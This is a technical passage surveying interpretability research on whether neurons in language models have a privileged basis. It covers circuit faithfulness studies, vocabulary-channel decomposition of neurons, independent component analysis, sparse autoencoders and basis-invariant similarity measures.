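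Input weights did best for the vast majority of concepts. Kearney took this as support for the theory that the elementwise activation function makes the hidden neurons special.

Kearney's study compares neurons with the singular vectors of the input weights instead of random directions, and these are a useful substitute. If the input matrix is UΣVᵀ, rotating the hidden layer by Uᵀ before the activation function turns the matrix into ΣVᵀ, whose rows are the singular vectors scaled by the singular values. The study therefore compares the neurons with one particular rotation of the same layer. For repeated tokens, the best accuracy is 0.94 with the original neurons and 0.62 after the rotation.

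The comparison favors neurons, because GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of them per layer and only 1,024 singular vectors. However, four times as many random candidates would improve the best alignment with a concept by only about a tenth. That may explain part of the small difference in the right-hand column, but not the large one in the left-hand column.

The output weights' second-place ranking is harder to explain, since no elementwise function follows them. Kearney suggests that their ranking results from that of the input weights, because many neurons write along the direction they read. Gerstner and Schütze later found many such neurons in newer models.

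### What a good score leaves open

Later work made description scores look less informative. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron was active on all the text its description covered and no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect on how the model handled those concepts.

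A more basic problem is that high scores don't require a trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of many sizes with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the usual scores were similar for both. A plausible reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about the input tokens, so an autoencoder can find directions for particular words even though the network has learned nothing.

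This weakens the case for learned features over neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced ways to score descriptions with less compute and presents autoencoder features as easier to interpret than neurons. They may well be, but a feature can be easy to describe because the text has simple regularities, even if the model's computation uses other units.

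### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how few units account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement with four types of sentence. In the first, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The other three either separate the subject and verb with a phrase or clause, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or place both inside a clause. Each type had 300 pairs of sentences for finding the relevant units and 40 more for testing.

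A *circuit* here is a set of units that supposedly does the work. To test it, the researchers replaced every unit of the same kind outside the circuit with its average activation, and measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. *Faithfulness* is

(difference with only the circuit intact − difference with everything averaged) / (normal difference − difference with everything averaged).

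*Completeness* is the same ratio when the circuit is averaged and everything else stays intact. Suppose the normal difference is 4 and averaging everything reduces it to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the model without the circuit gives 0.4, its faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so the researchers gave each unit an *attribution score*, an estimate of its effect on the output, and added units in order of that score. They first used integrated gradients, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the average gradient at ten points along the way.

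With this method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier circuit studies had used the outputs as their neuron baseline, although output coordinates aren't neurons in the sense used here. Switching to the activations closed most of the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, but autoencoders still needed somewhat fewer units.

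A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that fixes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization step, and the sigmoid factor in each SiLU at their values for the current input. Each gated unit is then a product of two linear terms. Multiplying the input of such a product by its gradient gives twice the output, just as x times the derivative of x² gives 2x², so RelP halves the gradient there. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

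About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the autoencoder features. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the model has 458,752 MLP neurons. Activations also outperformed outputs when the researchers calculated attributions without paired sentences, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

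Changing the attribution method therefore took neurons from looking somewhat worse than autoencoder features to looking equally good. RelP improved the results only slightly for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and not at all for those trained on the residual stream. The size of a circuit found by adding the highest-scoring units is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest possible circuit, so a better search could change the ranking again. The comparison also omits autoencoders trained on the hidden activations. Including them would test more directly whether learned directions improve on the neurons in the same space.

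The neurons in a small circuit may not have clear meanings. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, the automatic description of the highest-scoring neuron at the subject mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). After reading the neuron's strongest examples, the researchers concluded that its negative activations marked plural subjects in English, while its positive activations appeared, less cleanly, on plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron is clearly relevant to agreement, but the description doesn't show how.

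In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high attribution. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that some single neurons have a consistent role. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

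### Activations, outputs and the missing rotation

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that MLP activations give smaller circuits than MLP outputs because an elementwise function privileges the activations' basis, while nothing privileges the basis of the outputs. In an appendix, they report that the activations' attribution scores had a wider spread and more outliers, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total. The top-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

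These statistics show how the smaller circuits arise, but they don't explain why the scores are so uneven. The two spaces differ in more than their axes. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP has 14,336 hidden activations but only 4,096 output coordinates, and the model multiplies the activations by another matrix to get the outputs.

The extra matrix by itself makes no difference to a layer's total score. The output is W_out h, so if g is the gradient with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to the hidden activations is W_outᵀg. For any change Δh in the activations,

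Δh·(W_outᵀg) = (W_outΔh)·g.

The left-hand side sums the neurons' scores, and the right-hand side sums the output coordinates' scores. A layer therefore has the same total in both spaces, and only the division among coordinates differs. The difference in depth is also a difference in this division, so it can't mean that early MLPs have less effect when measured at their outputs.

If the effect were spread evenly, the wider space would need more units. But a wider layer also has room to give more features their own neurons, which could reduce the number needed.

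Arbitrary axes could easily produce a hundredfold difference. Suppose one neuron carried the whole effect and later layers read exactly the direction it writes to. A circuit of neurons would then need only that neuron. If the direction were random with respect to the output coordinates, each coordinate's share of the effect would be proportional to the square of the direction's component along it, and a circuit of coordinates would need the largest 44%, about 1,800, to account for 90% of the effect.

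The cleanest control would be to apply a random rotation after the activation function, undo it in W_out, and trace circuits in the rotated coordinates. This would change the axes but not the space. Bau and colleagues used a similar approach when they counted concept detectors after rotating an image network's activations. Arora and colleagues don't report this experiment.

A comparison with a random rotation would very probably favour the neurons. In the one-neuron example, a rotated circuit would need about 6,400 units to account for 90% of the effect, and any heavily uneven set of scores should become more even after a random rotation. The size of the change would be the useful result, because it would show how much of the hundredfold difference comes from the axes.

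Even then, the control would show only statistical alignment, and Adam might have caused some of it. Isolating the activation function's effect would require changing the function and retraining the model, as Godfrey and colleagues did with ResNet-50 and the Softmax Linear Units experiments did with language models.

### Looking for directions inside a neuron

Neurons can also be a starting point for finding better directions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into parts that each relate to a coherent group of words. It needs no text and doesn't require running the model.

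Taking the dot product of a weight vector w with each token's output vector gives one score per token. If w relates to only a few words, these scores have high kurtosis. In a test on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers of Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect this measure, because it uses the vocabulary's axes rather than the stream's.

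*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares models trained from five random starting points and identifies a small set of neurons that recur across them. Avrahamy and colleagues note that these neurons also had high vocabulary kurtosis. This suggests that some neurons in language models, like some in image networks, lie along directions that recur across training runs.

ROTATE looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still resembles w, by minimizing

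−λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. It obtains v by reflecting w, but since a reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, the real constraint is the cosine term. After finding one such vector, called a *vocabulary channel*, the method ignores the tokens that stood out in it and searches again. The researchers did this 50 times per weight vector, so the number of channels is a setting and not a count of the neuron's meanings.

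The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. In a separate test of coverage, a language model was given a passage that activated the neuron and had to pick the relevant channel's description from five options. As a baseline, they used the features of residual-stream autoencoders that best matched each neuron's weights.

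| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Autoencoder features that passed, better version | Passages matched to a channel | Passages matched to a feature, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

The first test is lenient. About 5% of irrelevant descriptions should pass its significance threshold, but the random baseline passed 17 to 25% of the time, perhaps because texts about any specific subject activate many neurons more than neutral texts do. In the second test, guessing would match 20% of passages. The autoencoders had also learned to reconstruct the residual stream rather than explain individual neurons, so it isn't surprising that a method designed for neurons did better.

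Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the neurons' gate vectors. On inputs assigned to the removed channel, the neuron's activation fell almost to zero, while on other inputs it hardly changed. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because they assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product. An experiment on output vectors gave independent support. When they removed a channel from an output vector and asked the model to put the vector into words, tokens belonging to that channel became 87 to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

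Combining the channels into one description per neuron also helped where earlier descriptions were weakest. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, these descriptions beat the best ones based on top activations in 63 to 69% of comparisons judged by a language model. Against a baseline that combined top activations with vocabulary scores, ROTATE was nearly tied on passages with the strongest activations but did better on those with moderate activations. Apparently, a neuron's strongest activations can reflect only one or two of its channels, while its weights contain others that respond more weakly.

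## Is a privileged basis necessary or sufficient for interpreting single units?

Neurons often beat random directions in these experiments, but that doesn't settle whether it makes sense to interpret a single coordinate in a layer without a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argued that it doesn't. One can write their argument in three steps:

1. If one can rotate a layer without changing the network's function, then what coordinate k measures is a fact about storage.
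2. An explanation of the network should not depend on storage.
3. So it is sensible to ask what coordinate k means only in a privileged basis.

### Examining the steps

The claim about storage is correct wherever the symmetry is exact, even in a nonlinear layer. For example, one can freely rotate a hidden layer with an isotropic activation function, so its individual units are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream.

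A privileged basis fixes the set of axes but not their numbering. A neuron's index only reflects where it is stored, and nothing but its weights distinguishes neuron 7 from neuron 8. Li and colleagues therefore predict that randomly reordering a pretrained model's hidden units should make the results of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights, vary no more than changing the random seed does. Reordering preserves the axes because it maps each neuron to exactly one neuron, whereas a rotation turns a coordinate into a mixture of many.

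Whether an explanation should ignore storage depends on what one wants to explain. Explaining why 4-bit rounding damages a model requires knowing the stored coordinates, but explaining how the model turns text into predictions does not. Requiring an explanation to depend only on the network's function would be too strong, because a network that looks up answers in a table can have the same function as one that calculates them, and a good explanation should distinguish the two. The second step is safe if it covers only changes of coordinates that the neighbouring weights can undo, because these changes preserve every intermediate step and alter only the coordinates used to store it.

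The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. They imply only that coordinate k can mean different things in equivalent networks, and it can still have a definite meaning in a particular one. For example, in the two-matrix network that copies its input, coordinate 1 is the first input number, although this isn't true of the rotated version.

### A randomly rotated copy

Suppose a language model has a residual stream of width 1,024 that one can freely rotate. A researcher finds that coordinate 7 has the value 8 on French text and 0 on all other text, while the other coordinates vary around zero with a typical size of 1. A copy of the model with a randomly rotated stream and weights adjusted to compensate makes the same predictions, but its coordinate 7 mixes all the original coordinates, with coefficients of about 1/32 in size.

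| Finding in the original | Coordinate 7 of the copy | Rotated French direction in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| It is 8 on French text and 0 elsewhere | French text shifts it by about 0.25, while other variation is about 1 | 8 and 0 |
| Setting it to zero removes the French signal | The signal changes by about 0.03 out of 8 | Removes the signal |
| Adding 8 to it adds a full French signal | The signal changes by about 0.25 | Adds the full signal |

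The findings about coordinate 7 fail in the copy, but the same findings about the French direction survive. In the original, this direction is e₇, with a 1 in position 7 and zeros elsewhere. In the copy it is Re₇, where R is the rotation, and

(Re₇)·(Rh) = e₇·h.

The colleague can find the direction without knowing R by subtracting the average activation vector for other text from the average for French text. This gives 8e₇ in the original and 8Re₇ in the copy.

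The original finding was therefore correct, but it was about a direction that happened to lie on an axis. The researcher would be wrong only to expect coordinate 7 to matter in the copy too, or to assume that coordinate 8 must be equally meaningful because it is also a stored coordinate.

The same test gives a different result in an MLP's hidden layer. A random rotation there would generally change the predictions, so the colleague could receive only a copy with its neurons reordered or rescaled. A finding about neuron 7 might become a finding about neuron 2,051, but it would still be about a single neuron.

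### Is it necessary?

A privileged basis is not strictly necessary for a single coordinate to be interpretable. Training can align a layer with its axes even where the architecture doesn't require it, as Adam does in the residual stream. If a residual stream coordinate responds only to French text, it is interpretable regardless of which rotations the architecture permits.

Without such alignment, though, an interpretable coordinate would be very unlikely. If a stream of width 1,024 represented 100,000 features in random directions, the feature closest to any given axis would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. An interpretable coordinate would therefore be evidence that training had favoured the axes, and researchers would need such evidence for each kind of model. In an MLP, the activation function gives them a reason to examine single coordinates before they have that evidence.

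Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also find meaningful directions in layers with no privileged basis, such as the gender direction in word embeddings. A *probe*, a linear readout trained on labelled examples, can find a direction for any property that such a layer represents linearly and the researcher can label.

Interpretation requires some way of choosing directions. There are infinitely many, most of them mix many features, and a search for directions that are easy to describe can find ones the network never uses. A privileged basis offers one way to choose. Any alternative method, when applied to a rotated copy of the network, should select the rotated versions of the directions it selected in the original. An ordinary probe does this, but a probe trained with an L1 penalty on its weights does not, because the penalty favours the axes in which the activations are stored.

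The condition that Elhage and colleagues call minimal is therefore needed to treat stored coordinates as natural units without further evidence, but a layer can be interpreted without it.

### Is it sufficient?

An MLP layer with 4,096 neurons provides 4,096 candidate directions, but none is guaranteed to be meaningful. If the layer represents 10,000 features, at least 5,904 cannot have a dedicated neuron.

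Whether a neuron represents a feature also depends on how "feature" is defined, and Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions. If any function of the input counts, every neuron represents a feature, but so does every random direction. If a feature must be a property that people can understand, a neuron may be important to the network without representing one. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might use a chemical property that nobody has identified.

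"Toy Models of Superposition" favors defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it describes this as slightly circular. This makes neurons the right units in large enough networks almost by definition, but it doesn't show that the network under study is large enough.

A neuron can also have a definite effect even if no short description fits the inputs that activate it. In the absolute-value network, one neuron suppressed an error that another neuron caused. Someone who knew the whole circuit could explain what the suppressing neuron was for, but a list of its most activating inputs probably wouldn't reveal this.

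### Axes from statistical independence

The data can single out axes even when the architecture does not. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each activation vector is a linear mixture of statistically independent factors, and tries to recover them. It first *whitens* the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. This leaves only a rotation to determine.

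If the factors are Gaussian, nothing in the data can determine this rotation, as in the earlier example of Gaussian feature strengths.

If instead two independent factors are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the possible points are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). A 45-degree rotation moves these points to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. Independence therefore distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones.

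Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, prove the general result for factors with smooth densities. In two dimensions, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the logarithms of the densities of the factors s₁ and s₂. If the coordinates are also independent after a rotation by the angle θ, the logarithm of their joint density must be a function of one coordinate plus a function of the other. Its mixed second derivative is then zero, which gives

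cos θ · sin θ · (φ₁″(s₁) − φ₂″(s₂)) = 0

for every s₁ and s₂. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, or φ₁″ and φ₂″ equal the same constant, which makes both factors Gaussian. The axes are therefore unique up to order, sign and scale if at most one factor is Gaussian.

The data single out the axes unless the log-densities have constant curvature. The proof resembles the earlier one showing that an elementwise activation function singles out the axes unless its slope is constant.

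Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on word embeddings for seven languages, each trained on separate text, and used translations only afterwards to match the axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, plants and meals appeared across the languages, while principal components matched less well. The heatmaps show only the 100 best-matching axes out of 300, which makes the overall agreement look stronger than it is, but the principal components were selected in the same way.

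The method also works on the residual stream. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied it to a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The activations were nearly Gaussian along random directions but not along the ICA directions, which is expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions.

Expert annotators confidently labelled 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components. One component scored about −22 on the word "after" in two test sentences, but between −1 and 1.5 on "when" and "through" in matched sentences. The annotators examined only ICA components, so the result doesn't show how many random directions they would have labelled confidently. The components with the highest kurtosis also tended to depend on the least context, so the search may favour detectors of words and short phrases over broader features.

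ICA finds the same components in a rotated copy of the activations. Because it whitens the data, it also finds them after the space is stretched. Liu and Han lose this second property because they scale each activation vector to length 1 before whitening, which commutes with rotations but not with stretching.

The assumptions of independent component analysis (ICA) are more of a problem. ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it can't give every feature its own direction if there are more features than dimensions. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) points out that ICA can return components that contain only noise if there are fewer factors than dimensions. ICA also assumes that features are independent, but real features may not be. For example, French text is more likely than other text to mention Paris.

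Sparsity can replace the non-Gaussian condition in some cases. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a suitably sparse pattern of connections between factors and observed variables can determine the rotation even for Gaussian factors. This result doesn't help with an arbitrary stream basis, because a random rotation of the observed variables would make the connections dense.

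### Directions from effects on later layers

ICA can find a direction that the network ignores. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tried to avoid this with the method in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which has two main steps:

1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Measure how the next layer's features change with each remaining direction, over many inputs. Rotate to the singular vectors of these gradients, drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by their effect.

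In the two-matrix network that adds its inputs, this method would keep only the direction (1, 1)/√2 if the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance. In the rotated version, it would keep (0, 1), which is the same direction in the new coordinates.

The method did well on small image networks trained on CIFAR-10. In every layer and all five training runs, it needed fewer connections between directions than principal components did to preserve accuracy. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This correction requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to improve the network, but it confirms that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

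Results on language models were weak. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked the token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. One direction was most active on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate activations. Principal components were about as easy to interpret as these directions. A direction can evidently affect the next layer without having a short description.

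Apollo Research called the work "mostly a negative result". The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and one of the researchers guessed that this is false for language models. That would explain the failure, but the experiments didn't test the guess directly.

### Learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders drop that assumption. In a typical one, the activation vector h determines a list of feature strengths

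f = ReLU(Eh + b),

one for each learned direction. This collection of directions, the *dictionary*, usually contains many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that dictionary learning is otherwise very similar to ICA, apart from allowing for noise.

The autoencoder's ReLU gives f a privileged basis, even if h has none. By the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues, one can reorder or positively rescale the entries of f but not freely mix them. If the stream rotates by R, replacing E with ERᵀ and rotating the learned directions leaves the feature strengths unchanged. The autoencoder's units are neurons in the architectural sense, but they belong to a second network that the researchers added.

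The privileged basis of a sparse autoencoder's hidden units doesn't show that the original model uses those units. Different training choices can produce different dictionaries for the same residual stream. *ReSAE* (2026), for example, presents a method that predicts a layer's activations from an earlier layer with a linear map plus a constant, then trains the autoencoder on what remains. This focuses the dictionary on information that the earlier layer doesn't linearly predict.

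ICA and sparse autoencoders also find partly different directions. For each sampled ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest direction in a public autoencoder's dictionary. The median cosine similarity was about 0.43 in each of the three models, and values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. Some of the autoencoder directions with the highest cosines were active on the same tokens as their ICA components, while those with the lowest were inactive on those tokens. Two reasonable methods can therefore give researchers different units to study, so experiments on the model itself are important.

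### Quantities that do not depend on the basis

Some questions don't require researchers to choose directions. Elhage and colleagues put a layer's feature directions in the columns of a matrix W and define the layer as having superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, which means the directions are linearly dependent. An invertible change of basis can't make dependent directions independent, so whether a layer has superposition doesn't depend on the basis, unlike whether its features align with the axes.

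| Quantity | Changes of basis that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Whether feature directions are linearly independent | any invertible matrix |
| Dimension of the subspace that the activations fill | any invertible matrix |
| Accuracy of the best linear readout | any invertible matrix |
| Dot product of a reading vector with a writing vector | any invertible matrix |
| Distances and cosines between activation vectors | rotations |
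| Variances of the principal components | rotations |
| Kurtosis of a vector's coordinates | reorderings |

The right way to compare two layers depends on which transformations the layers allow. A common method, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), measures whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both layers. The usual version calculates similarity with dot products, so rotating either layer doesn't affect the result. This is appropriate for a residual stream that allows rotations, but in a ReLU layer it means CKA can't be used to tell whether the two networks have the same neurons.

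Godfrey and colleagues therefore designed a version for ReLU layers that replaces the dot product with the largest product of matching coordinates. If two inputs both have the activation vector (1, 1), the dot product is 2 and the largest product is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both vectors become (0, √2). The dot product is still 2, but the largest product rises from 1 to 2, so this version detects the rotation.
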